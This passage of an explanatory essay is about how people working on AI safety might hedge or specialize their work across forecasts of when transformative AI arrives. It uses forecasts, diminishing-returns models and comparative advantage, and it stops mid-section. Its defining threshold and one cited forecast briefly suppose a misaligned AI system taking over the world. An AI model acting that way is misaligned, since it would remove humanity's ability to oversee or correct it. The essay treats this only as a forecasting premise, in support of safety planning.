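# Hedging or specializing: how funders, organizations and researchers in AI safety can divide bets on when transformative AI arrives

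## What does it mean to bet on an AI arrival date, or to hedge across several?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research into making AI systems behave as their makers intend, and policy, from national laws to AI companies' internal rules. The value of much of this work depends on when dangerous systems arrive. A safety procedure for a company's next model helps most if that model, or one soon after it, is dangerous. A student who begins a doctorate this year will be most useful in five years or more. Nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, so people who fund or do this work are betting on a date, whether or not they think of it that way. How they should divide those bets among themselves is a separate problem from predicting the date, and it has received much less attention.

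### Transformative AI and the year it arrives

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilization. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher who works on catastrophic risks, sets the threshold at a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because events after that point will probably disrupt any plan that has not yet matured, so plans should produce results before then.

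Other forecasters predict when different events will happen, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at about the human level across most mental work, or superintelligence, which means AI far above that level. Two people who name different years may therefore not disagree. Even Ord's threshold may cover more than one event. A reader replying to him objected that the power to take over and the doubling of progress could plausibly come years apart.

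The arrival date is the year in which transformative AI appears. A person's "timelines" are a probability distribution over arrival dates, with some probability on 2028, some on 2029, and so on. Ord argues for keeping this distribution wide because well-informed people disagree by decades, and many of them individually give a wide range. Ord's own distribution, from early 2026, has a median of 2038, with a 10 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and a 10 percent chance that it is more than a century away.

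It helps to divide such a distribution into three ranges, counting from December 2026: short (within about three years), medium (three to ten years) and long (more than ten years). On a rough reading, Ord's figures put 10 to 20 percent of the probability on short dates, about a third on medium ones and a little over half on long ones.

A single year leaves out most of this information. Ord reproduces an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and a tenth of the probability was on dates more than 25 years away. Ord sorted the forecast by US presidential term and got 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent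 for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. On these numbers, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Those figures are already old. On 5 November 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of the AI developer Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speedup. The assessment moved many forecasts, even though a doubling of AI progress at one company is much less than Ord's doubling of science and technology as a whole.

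The largest move came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in August reported dates only slightly shorter than before. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean the point at which a company would get more from automated researchers alone than from the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

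Lifland and colleagues start from METR's figure and estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4 percent. Several simple extrapolations from the new estimate put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027. They wrote in a hurry, warn of possible modeling errors, and name the METR report, a study of one company, as their biggest single source. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so anyone who expects a slowdown would put the dates later.

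Others have also changed their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months at the present pace. The round-up also has a section on the many skeptics.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey that predates all this, gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks of every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, that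 expert gave a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore roughly 20 percent (80 percent of 25 percent). Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, put the 50 percent mark at 2047.

The panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting the panel's answers. But errors over 18 months don't show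 how many years earlier a forecast of 2050 should be.

So informed people still differ widely. Someone who accepts the November forecast, and counts the automation of all white-collar work as transformative, gives roughly even odds that transformative AI arrives in 2027 alone, while someone who stays with the spring panel gives about a one in five chance that it arrives at any point in the next thirteen years. The forecasts also change faster than most projects do, so a research program chosen to fit one forecast may still have years to run when that forecast changes. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months.

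### How a piece of work becomes a bet

A timeline bet is a choice of work or grant whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Often this is just because of how long the work takes. Governance inside an AI developer, such as deciding who must sign off before the company deploys a new model, can matter even if transformative AI arrives very soon, since a handful of people can change a company's rules in weeks. Building a career or a community suits medium to long timelines, because newcomers need years to gain skill and seniority, and more years to train the people who follow them.

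The value of other work depends on the arrival date because the date affects who will have influence. If transformative AI comes very soon, it will most likely come from today's leading companies, and the governments with power over them will have the most influence. Work on China's domestic policy and on policy in middle powers (countries with some international influence, but less than the United States or China) therefore matters more on medium and long timelines. US government policy matters at almost any date, so working on it is hardly a bet on timelines.

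A project's assumptions also go out of date. Ord points out that if AI arrives in 2028, the US president and the leading companies will probably be the same as when he wrote. By 2035, there will have been two more presidential elections, and the leading companies may have failed after an investment bubble burst. The large language models behind today's systems did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Tailoring work closely to present circumstances therefore helps if AI comes soon but hurts if it comes late.

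Probability alone does not settle which bet is better. The other half of the sum is leverage: how much good a unit of work does if a given arrival date turns out to be the true one. The expected value of a project is the probability of each range of dates times the good the project does in that range, added up:

*expected value = p(short) × v(short) + p(medium) × v(medium) + p(long) × v(long)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governance project inside a developer does 10 units of good if AI arrives at a short date, 2 at a medium date and none at a long one, while a training program for students does none, 4 and 6. A person who puts 15 percent on short dates, 30 percent on medium and 55 percent on long, which is not far from Ord's beliefs, can expect 2.1 units from the governance project and 4.5 from the training program. With beliefs of 60, 25 and 15 percent, the governance project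 does better, with 6.5 units to the training program's 1.9. The governance project also keeps a fifth of its value if AI arrives at a medium date instead of a short one. That share is its transfer, and a project with high transfer is a safer bet than it would seem from its target date alone.

### Hedging and specializing

To hedge is to spread one's own effort or money over several ranges of arrival dates. To specialize is to put all or nearly all of it into one range. (Ord uses "hedging" more narrowly, for giving short dates somewhat more weight than their probability warrants, because the world would be least prepared for them.)

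Funders, organizations and researchers all face this choice. A foundation or donor that endows doctoral scholarships in AI safety is betting on medium or long dates. A think tank that assigns its whole staff to Canadian or Japanese AI policy is making a similar bet. A researcher has only one career to commit. Someone who leaves a doctorate unfinished to join an AI developer's governance team is betting on short dates, and will regret not having the degree if transformative AI arrives late.

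None of these people has to believe that the date they work toward is the likely one. A researcher can hold a distribution as wide as Ord's and still spend every working hour on short dates, provided that others work on the rest. What others do matters because of diminishing returns, since each additional team on the same problem usually adds less than the one before. The field portfolio is the total of everyone's AI safety work, sorted by the arrival dates for which it is useful. Does each actor need to spread its own work across dates, or does only the total need to be spread?

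One answer is that everyone should hedge by dividing their effort according to how likely each arrival date is. They don't need to know what others are doing, and if everyone hedges this way, the field's total effort is spread across dates too. But effort does not always divide cleanly. Two years on a company's governance team and half a doctorate may be worth less than either one done properly.

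Alternatively, people could specialize, so that the field as a whole is hedged even though its members are not. Each person would follow comparative advantage, taking the work for which they give up less than others would. This uses talent better, but someone has to notice when too few people are preparing for a range of dates, and nobody directs the field. Ord suspects that AI safety professionals may have gone beyond hedging and bet outright on early arrival, but he is unsure because the full portfolio is hard to see. Anyone who assumes that others are covering the unpopular dates may be free-riding on their work, or may be wrong that they are doing it.

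Another answer is that nearly everyone should bet on early dates first and turn to later ones if AI has not arrived. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* that most people should focus on early dates, partly because work aimed at them transfers well to later ones. The essay itself leans toward more projects that need five years or longer to produce results, and such projects are hard to start late.

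## Why might a field need a spread of bets when its members do not?

The case for spreading bets across the field, rather than having each member spread its own, rests on diminishing returns. Because of them, where a newcomer is most useful depends on where others already work. For most newcomers, that is a single place, as a small model shows.

### A hundred people and two dates

Suppose AI will arrive at either a short date or a long one (the same reasoning extends to three ranges), and let x be the number of people who work on each. The value of the field's work is

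*value = w(short) × ln x(short) + w(long) × ln x(long)*

Each weight w is the probability of that date times the leverage of work on it, before adjusting for crowding. The natural logarithm, ln, adjusts for crowding because it rises more and more slowly, so going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200.

The model derives from one in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report also gives a reason for using a logarithm. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe. If the figure is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units of effort as between 100 and 1,000, every tenfold increase in effort raises the chance of success by the same amount. One more unit of work then raises it by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people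 will do on the problem before they need the answer.

Cotton-Barratt compared arrival within 20 years with arrival 20 to 70 years out, using estimates collected from researchers at the institute. On the median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. Work on early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what it would require, and the later problem would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much. A second version of the model, in which work done now attracts more work in future, instead made work on later arrival 1.5 times as valuable. Using a different researcher's estimates could also change which came out ahead.

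The weights are no easier to set today. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a world in which full automation of AI research takes until 2045. The safety community would have about twenty more years to learn and gather resources, but it might lack good ways to use them if the field had grown crowded or leading AI development had moved to China. This uncertainty affects the inputs but not the method. The value of the field's work is linear in each weight, so someone who can't decide whether the weight on short dates is 0.3 or 0.5 can use 0.4.

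So take 0.4 for short dates and 0.6 for long ones, as an invented example. One more person adds w/x, the weight divided by the number of people already there. Whenever that figure is higher for one date than for the other, moving somebody across raises the total. At the best split the two figures are therefore equal:

*w(short) / x(short) = w(long) / x(long)*

The field should therefore divide its people in proportion to the weights. With 100 people, 40 should work on short timelines and 60 on long ones.

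Now suppose 70 people actually work on short dates and 30 on long ones. One more person on short dates adds 0.4/70, or 0.0057. One more on long dates adds 0.6/30, or 0.02, which is three and a half times as much. A newcomer who hedges by copying the ideal split, spending 40 percent of each week on short dates and 60 percent on long ones, adds 0.0143.

| How the newcomer spends the week | Value added in a field split 70/30 | Value added in a field split 40/60 |
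|---|---|---|
| All on short dates | 0.0057 | 0.01 |
| All on long dates | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 40 percent short, 60 percent long | 0.0143 | 0.01 |

The hedger in the 70/30 field gives up more than a quarter of the good that a specialist in long dates would do. It is a mistake to use a target for the whole field's effort to divide one person's week. At 70/30, the field's 100 people achieve about as much as 82 or 83 people would if they divided themselves well. Thirty people could close the gap by switching to long dates. If nobody switches, closing it takes 75 newcomers, all working on long dates. Newcomers who all notice the gap at once may overshoot, however.

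Once the field reaches 40/60, both figures are 0.01 and a newcomer gains almost nothing by hedging personally. Splitting the week between the two dates beats the better specialization by about a third of one percent, because a whole extra person slightly crowds whichever date they join.

None of this depends much on the logarithm. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a small budget is best spent entirely where the curve is steepest. *The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof, applies this argument to donations and extends it to gifts of time. It allows exceptions for predictable thresholds, such as a project that needs exactly two more staff, and for budgets large enough to cause diminishing returns by themselves, as a big foundation's may be.

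### The cost of a divided week

The model assumes that half a week of work is worth half as much as a full week, which favors people who hedge by splitting their time. *Doing good together*, an article by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, compares a person who learns design, engineering and marketing to build software alone with a team in which each member masters one of them. The team produces far more. Specializing has the same advantage in timeline bets. Someone who advises an AI developer on its next release has to follow the company's plans week by week, while someone who trains doctoral students has to build up courses and supervision over years.

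If dividing the week wastes a tenth of it, a hedger in the balanced field adds 0.009, while a specialist in either date adds 0.01. That loss more than cancels the third of a percent. If all 100 people hedge in this way, the two dates get the equivalent of 36 and 54 people, which is the right balance but ten fewer people in total.

Hedging can also make the work vague. In a talk on AI strategy, Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued against doing whatever seems generally good for all arrival dates, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they picture a specific scenario. For arrival within ten years, that might mean asking the few people already in a position to act what help they need. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people should plan most projects, and perhaps their whole body of work, around one main scenario, while the community as a whole covers the range of scenarios.

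Someone who specializes in one timeline still has to avoid doing damage in the others. Cotton-Barratt's example is a campaign to announce that AI is definitely coming in five years. If it takes 25, then by year 15 many people will have heard the warning before and will stop listening. Whoever runs such a campaign should count that harm as well as any benefit if AI arrives soon.

The model's lesson applies to the bulk of a person's effort, but small divisions of time can also be worthwhile. Returns on a person's main job diminish within the week, so an afternoon spent reviewing scholarship applications may do more good than a fifth afternoon on that job.

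### Diminishing returns and dislike of risk

Many people would instead defend personal hedging because it seems reckless to stake a whole career on one date. This is an argument from risk aversion, the preference for a surer result over a gamble with the same average. It is easy to confuse with the argument from diminishing returns, because both seem to support spreading out. But diminishing returns matter even to someone who doesn't dislike risk, because they are a fact about the work rather than an attitude to outcomes. Risk aversion can favor a spread even where the hundredth person adds as much as the first.

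The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that aversion to risk can justify hedging. In her example, a donor has $200 to divide between two charities. Each $100 does either one or two units of good, depending on whether the charity's approach works, and the two approaches are equally likely to work. A donor who cares only about the average result has no reason to prefer any division of the money, but a "risk-avoidant" donor, who gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability, prefers to split it. That preference is strongest when one approach works only if the other fails. Arrival dates fit this description because transformative AI can't first arrive both early and late.

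Buchak's example seems to support hedging by a cautious researcher when the status quo is "flat", meaning that the world is equally good in every case until the donor gives. Buchak then drops that assumption and concludes that if others give at least $200 more to charity A than to charity B, the risk-avoidant donor should give the entire $200 to B, as a hedge on "our" bet. A person who dislikes risk to the world and notices that others have crowded into one option therefore has a reason to specialize in the other.

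The two-date model gives the same result. A newcomer might think early arrival would go much worse, because the world would be less prepared, and so count any improvement in that case double. This raises the weight on short dates from 0.4 to 0.8. In the 70/30 field, one more person on short dates now adds 0.0114, which is less than the 0.02 added by one more on long dates, so the newcomer spends the whole week on long dates. In the 40/60 field, the newcomer spends it all on short dates, where one more person adds 0.02 rather than 0.01. Risk aversion moves the best split for the field from 40 people on short dates to about 57, but it doesn't give the newcomer a reason to divide the week in either field.

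Risk aversion about final outcomes gives a small actor almost no reason to hedge. It puts extra weight on whichever arrival date would be worse, and one researcher changes the outcome too little to affect which date that is. The exception would be if both dates looked exactly equally bad, so that one person's work decided which was worse. This is Buchak's "flat status quo", and it describes AI risk poorly. Risk aversion matters much more for money that people give collectively, which Buchak thinks they should diversify. James Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects Buchak's argument for individual donors but agrees that large grantmakers can have good reasons to split their giving.

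Personal hedging may feel prudent because it reduces a different risk. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the desire to make a difference* that people are often averse to the risk that they themselves will have achieved nothing. In one of their cases, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and two promising health charities to choose between, and he thinks each has a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that his giving does no good falls to perhaps 25 percent. Splitting makes him less likely to have achieved nothing, but it doesn't reduce the world's risk to a comparable degree, because his $1,000 is a tiny part of what happens.

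Another of their cases shows how this kind of caution can defeat its own purpose. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project is certain to save two lives but does a little harm. The risky project saves four lives or none, and if both men choose it, exactly one of them will save four. Each wants to be certain of saving somebody, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do the harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to save four lives and would have done no harm.

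Two researchers who each split their weeks between preparing for short and long dates are in much the same position, except that the harm is the effort wasted by dividing their attention. If each prepared for a different date instead, one would turn out to have prepared for something that never came, but both dates would have had one researcher's full attention.

Greaves and colleagues say that the desire for a safe personal record isn't benevolence, but they don't call it wrong, and they allow that it may make a life more meaningful. People who divide up the work should expect to encounter this desire. Cotton-Barratt observed that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look wasted afterwards, and suspected that this drives people away from preparing for dates that are improbable but important.

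### When everyone trusts the same forecast

Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, notes that a young charity with many possible funders needn't worry much about any one of them failing, because a few will probably do well. This works when the funders' fortunes are largely independent. But the arrival of transformative AI is a single event for everyone, so a field is no safer for having many members if they all bet on the same date.

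An error in a shared forecast is harder to notice. Suppose the true weights are still 0.4 for short dates and 0.6 for long ones, but everyone has read the same persuasive analysis and believes they are 0.7 and 0.3. People sort themselves until neither date seems to offer more. This happens with 70 people on short dates and 30 on long ones, since 0.7/70 and 0.3/30 both equal 0.01. The field then looks balanced to its members, and even diverse, because 30 people work on dates that most of their colleagues think less important. A newcomer who does the same calculation sees no gap to fill, although under the true weights one more person on long dates would add three and a half times as much as one more on short dates. Hedging doesn't protect against this either, because if all 100 people divide their own weeks 70/30, they reproduce the same error.

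Adding more people doesn't reduce an error they all share. Suppose each person's estimate of how much weight to give early arrival dates is typically off by 10 percentage points for reasons unique to that person, and by another 10 because of a source that everyone shares. When estimates are averaged, independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so across 100 people the individual errors fall to about one point while the shared error stays at 10.

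Forecasts of AI progress do contain shared errors. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was close on a very hard mathematics benchmark (40 percent, against a result of 40.7) but too low on simple computer-use tasks (60 percent, against 72.6) and on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (by 20 points). Individual errors in opposite directions largely cancel in a median, so most of a 20-point gap is error that the forecasters shared. The underestimates that Todd later found also suggest shared error. The AI Futures Project's November forecast could contain a shared error too, since it relies so heavily on METR's report.

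Cotton-Barratt recommends that people give the real reasons for their beliefs, including unimpressive ones such as having read a blog post by somebody clever. Otherwise, ten people who got their view from the same post can seem to have reached it independently.

### The portfolio approach

The newcomer's calculation assumed that the 70 and the 30 would stay fixed. 80,000 Hours calls this single-player reasoning, in which a person works out the best action assuming that everyone else's actions stay constant. That assumption is often fair, for instance when other donors give out of emotional attachment and won't adjust to anyone else's gift. It fails among people who share an aim and watch what the others do.

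Suppose Amy takes a job on long dates that Bob would otherwise have filled. The value of her decision depends on what Bob does instead, and on what anyone he displaces does in turn. If he finds other long-date work, the field has one more person there than it would have had, and in the 70/30 field Amy's decision was worth 0.02. If he moves to short dates, it was worth 0.0057. If he leaves AI safety altogether, it may have been worth nothing. A simple single-player analysis gives Amy no credit, since the work would have happened without her, but it leaves out these later moves.

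In place of single-player reasoning, 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach", a name it credits to Cotton-Barratt. The approach has three steps:

1. List the best opportunities open to the whole community.
2. Work out the ideal allocation of people across them.
3. Ask what you can do to move the community toward that allocation over the coming years.

The question for an individual becomes which good opportunities other people are neglecting, rather than which opportunity is best in general. 80,000 Hours applies this to timing as well as subject matter. Some opportunities produce results quickly and others far in the future, and each type has diminishing returns, so some members should aim for early results while others build skills and institutions that will become useful much later.

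The approach also favors deeper specialization. People who plan alone have an incentive to stay flexible so they can fill whatever gap appears. If everyone does this, the community ends up with many generalists and few experts. 80,000 Hours is unsure how much more people should specialize, but suggests they might accept several more years of specialist training than they otherwise would. For work on AI, that advice makes sense only if transformative AI arrives late enough for the training to be useful.

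This advice is hard to follow because nobody has a full list of the opportunities, and many worthwhile swaps never happen. 80,000 Hours accepts that real communities respond only partly, and treats the three steps as something to approximate. Cotton-Barratt gives more of the work to the group, whose members should discuss how likely each scenario is, how much leverage they have in it and how quickly returns diminish. Each person can then judge where the community departs from the ideal and whether they are well placed to correct it.

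Cotton-Barratt also explains why it isn't enough for each person to multiply each scenario's likelihood by their leverage in it and work on the one with the highest product. Leverage changes as people take up the opportunities. If everyone calculated properly and kept revising as others acted, the field would in theory reach the right spread of bets. But if people all calculate only once, at the same time, they can all choose the same scenario.

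AI safety researchers had already discussed the idea of a portfolio, though not always in terms of when transformative AI would arrive. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Victoria Krakovna (2017) argued that research teams should work from different technical assumptions, such as how closely future systems will resemble present ones, so that at least some of them turn out to be right. On this view, a controversial research program can be worthwhile because nobody else is exploring its assumptions. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for highly theoretical work.

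### A field is not an agent

One may object that advice about what the field should do is addressed to nobody, because a field cannot make decisions. The philosopher Jeff McMahan made a similar point in defense of effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's time and money. When a critic complained that the movement attended only to individuals, McMahan, who could decide only his own actions, replied, "I am neither a community nor a state."

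In *Doing good together*, a 2017 talk that shares its title with the 80,000 Hours article, Hilary Greaves answers by separating two claims. She rejects the collectivist claim that people must reason about the group as an agent in its own right because no individual makes any difference in large undertakings. She accepts the coordination claim that some of the best things an individual can do involve making plans with other people.

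The argument uses the example of a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Most shoppers who buy a chicken cause no extra deaths, but a shopper who doesn't know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. That shopper therefore causes one death on average, the same as if they had bought from the farm. An individual could expect to make no difference, even though the whole crowd does, only if they knew both which sales trigger an order and how many other people were buying. Greaves finds that implausible for large political efforts.

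It is just as implausible for AI safety. A university might open a research center on long-date problems only once enough people want to work there. A newcomer who can't tell how close the university is to that point should estimate the value of joining by multiplying the small chance of tipping the decision by the value of the whole center.

The two-date model therefore does not assume a collective agent. The newcomer takes the 70 and the 30 as given, like the probability of early arrival, and compares 0.0057 with 0.02 to decide what to do with their own career. The field needs a spread in the sense that the world goes better if the total is spread, which can be true even though nobody chooses the total.

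Greaves's reply doesn't guarantee that individuals who reason well will reach the best total. Greaves and colleagues describe two friends, Malin and Jill, who both prefer curry to pizza but care most about eating together. Each expects the other to choose pizza, so they both choose it. This doesn't happen in the two-date model if newcomers arrive one at a time and have the weights right, because each newcomer who goes where one more person adds most brings the field closer to its best split.

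Real projects often need several people at once. A professor could supervise doctorates on long-date problems and a donor could pay for them, but each may stay with short dates because the other seems committed to short dates. Malin and Jill would have gone to the curry house if one had phoned the other. A similar call between the professor and the donor might do more good than anything either could achieve alone on short or long dates.

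## Who is better placed to work on short dates, and who on long ones?

Newcomers in the two-date model were interchangeable, so it didn't matter which of them joined the 30 people on long dates. Real newcomers differ. A policy manager at an AI developer may be able to change a safety procedure next month, while a first-year student can't. The field achieves more if its members take such differences into account, which economists do with the idea of comparative advantage. The idea is easy to misapply, because the right person for a job is sometimes worse at it than another candidate and better at a different job.

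### Ann, Ben and two jobs

In 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, two people choose between outreach and research. The version below keeps the original numbers but changes the options to short-date and long-date work. The numbers are expected units of good, so they already account for how likely each date is.

| Person | Short-date work | Long-date work |
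|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 |

If there were room for everybody, single-player reasoning would serve them well. Both should work on short dates, for a total of 11.

Now suppose that each kind of work can use only one person, as when a developer's governance team has one vacancy and a new doctoral program needs one director. If Ann takes the short-date job and Ben the long-date one, they do 7 + 1 = 8 units of good. If they swap jobs, they do 4 + 2 = 6. So Ben should take the long-date job, although he is worse at it than at the short-date job and worse at it than Ann. Moving Ann from short dates to long ones would lose 5 units, whereas moving Ben loses only 3.

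This works only if Ben goes along with it. If he takes the short-date job regardless, Ann would add nothing by joining him, so she should take the long-date job and do 2 units of good. Ben's choice changes which job is best for her, even though her abilities are the same.

The result also depends on places being scarce. In a large field the hundredth person still adds something, so we should compare how much short-date work each person gives up for every unit of long-date work. Ann gives up 3.5 units (7 divided by 2) and Ben gives up 4. Suppose long dates become so neglected that each unit of work on them is worth 3.7 times as much as before. Ann's 2 units are then worth 7.4, more than her 7 on short dates, while Ben's 1 is worth 3.7, less than his 4. Ann should now move to long dates and Ben should stay on short ones, which is the reverse of the advice when they are filling single vacancies.

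### Does AI safety meet the conditions?

80,000 Hours names three conditions that make a person's comparative advantage likely to differ from the job they would choose alone. One is that roles have diminishing returns or complement each other, as when a conference needs both organizers and publicity. In its example of complementary roles, thirty people could each do 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and another thirty could each do 1 unit or donate $2. Employing a direct worker costs $2. The best plan is for the second group to donate, even though its members can each give less, because their $60 employs everyone in the first group, who together produce 90 units. If twenty people from the first group donate instead, their $80 employs the other forty people, who together produce only 60 units.

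AI safety work has diminishing returns, and some roles in the field complement each other. Students need supervisors, for example, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of hiring evidence, describes a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior people to mentor them. But work on short dates and work on long dates don't complement each other, because transformative AI will first arrive either early or late. Good preparation for one case doesn't make preparation for the other more valuable, so the value of doing both is the sum of their separate values.

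If the two jobs multiplied each other's value, Ann would do better on long dates and Ben on short ones, since 2 × 4 is more than 7 × 1. (In an appendix by 80,000 Hours, the original arrangement is still better under multiplication, because Ben's counterpart scores 3 instead of 4.) With diminishing returns and no multiplication, the original arrangement does better. For example, if value grows with the square root of the work on each date, Ann on short dates and Ben on long ones gives 3.65, the reverse gives 3.41, and both on short dates gives 3.32.

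The second condition is that people respond to each other's choices. To do so, they have to hear what the field needs, be willing to act on it, and roughly agree on what is best. Agreement is the weak point in AI safety, where informed forecasts differ by decades. People may also respond too slowly. 80,000 Hours expects news of a shortage in its own community to spread eventually, and at least some people to then fill the gap. That may be soon enough for work on long dates, but if a gap in short-date work takes two years to attract anyone, most of the three-year range has gone. Someone considering a short-date job should therefore ask who else will actually take it this year, and give less weight to who would take it in a well-coordinated field.

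Finally, the case for splitting up is stronger when people's skills match the field's needs poorly, though this isn't strictly necessary. Two identical people who are both better at short-date work should still split up if each job has only one place. The clearest mismatch in AI safety is in seniority. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers told the training organization BlueDot that they most want people who can lead work independently and start at once. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight organizations on 17 June. Of those jobs, 6 percent were open to people early in their careers and 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. The count covers only advertised jobs, so it is weak evidence of what the field needs, but it fits the mentor shortage.

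Senior people are therefore in Ann's position. Many of them would do the most good working on short dates if they considered only their own work, but long-date programs need supervisors to make good use of their students. If the students have nobody else to teach them, a senior researcher's comparative advantage may be supervising them. If a somewhat less experienced colleague could supervise nearly as well, that colleague should do it instead.

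### Dividing dates by position and career stage

Advice on this usually depends on a person's job and career stage. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people now working at leading AI developers or in key government roles should focus more on very short dates, and high-school students on longer ones. This holds even if they all have the same forecast. Someone who gives early arrival only a 15 percent chance may still do the most good by preparing for it, if they will be involved when a company decides whether to release a dangerous system. A sixteen-year-old with the same forecast will be only nineteen when the short range ends, and is unlikely to have that kind of influence by then.

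Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar argument in a May interview. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary (2026), Todd sets out scenarios from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that people needn't all bet on the shortest one, because a new graduate and a senior official have such different leverage. Age and job title are only rough guides, though. A graduate who could master a narrow policy question within a year might still be useful on short dates, and a senior academic with no links to government or AI companies might not be.

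Delaney also lists general reasons for favoring early or late dates, some of which apply more to certain people than to others. Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later. Some are best at work that has to happen in a fixed order, such as building toward an international agreement, which can't be rushed at the end. Someone whose skill is advocating for regulation in Washington might expect the present administration to ignore them and therefore hope to achieve more under a later one.

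Two people with the same job and the same forecast may still have reason to prepare for different arrival dates if they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk may come from AI arriving unusually early, so a person who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should prepare for early arrival. If catastrophe is very likely, the world may have a realistic chance of avoiding it only when AI arrives late, so work on late arrival may be worth more.

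Delaney tentatively suggests that the field as a whole focus on dates around the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the year by which one sees a 30 percent chance of arrival. With Ord's distribution from early 2026, that is in the early 2030s. For someone who now gives even odds of arrival by the end of 2027, it is 2027. The rule favors early dates, but which years count as early depends on the forecast used, and Delaney calls the rule very simplistic.

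Cotton-Barratt's 2017 talk contained much of this reasoning, although it did not match occupations to dates. It divided the future into four scenarios, with AI arriving within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later. Cotton-Barratt thought that leverage probably varied most between individuals in the earliest scenario. Some people were already in a position to act, while many others might have no meaningful way to contribute. Anyone planning to get a computer science degree and then a doctorate would be too late for that scenario, but the plan suited the second, which left time to develop careers, networks and new academic fields. In the third, today's leading figures may have retired by the time AI arrives, and the priority was to lay solid foundations rather than to build quickly. In the fourth, the priority was to build broad institutions that would help later generations solve problems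 nobody could yet foresee.

The first of these periods ends in 2027. A student who followed the advice for the second scenario, starting a degree in 2017 and going on to a doctorate, might be finishing about now and joining an AI developer. Their training began as a bet on later arrival, but they would now be well placed to work on short dates, so nobody should treat their assignment as permanent.

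### What the leverage estimates add

Forethought, a research organization, has tried to quantify some of these differences. In a January 2026 note, also published as *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. These fall in the short, medium and long ranges used here.

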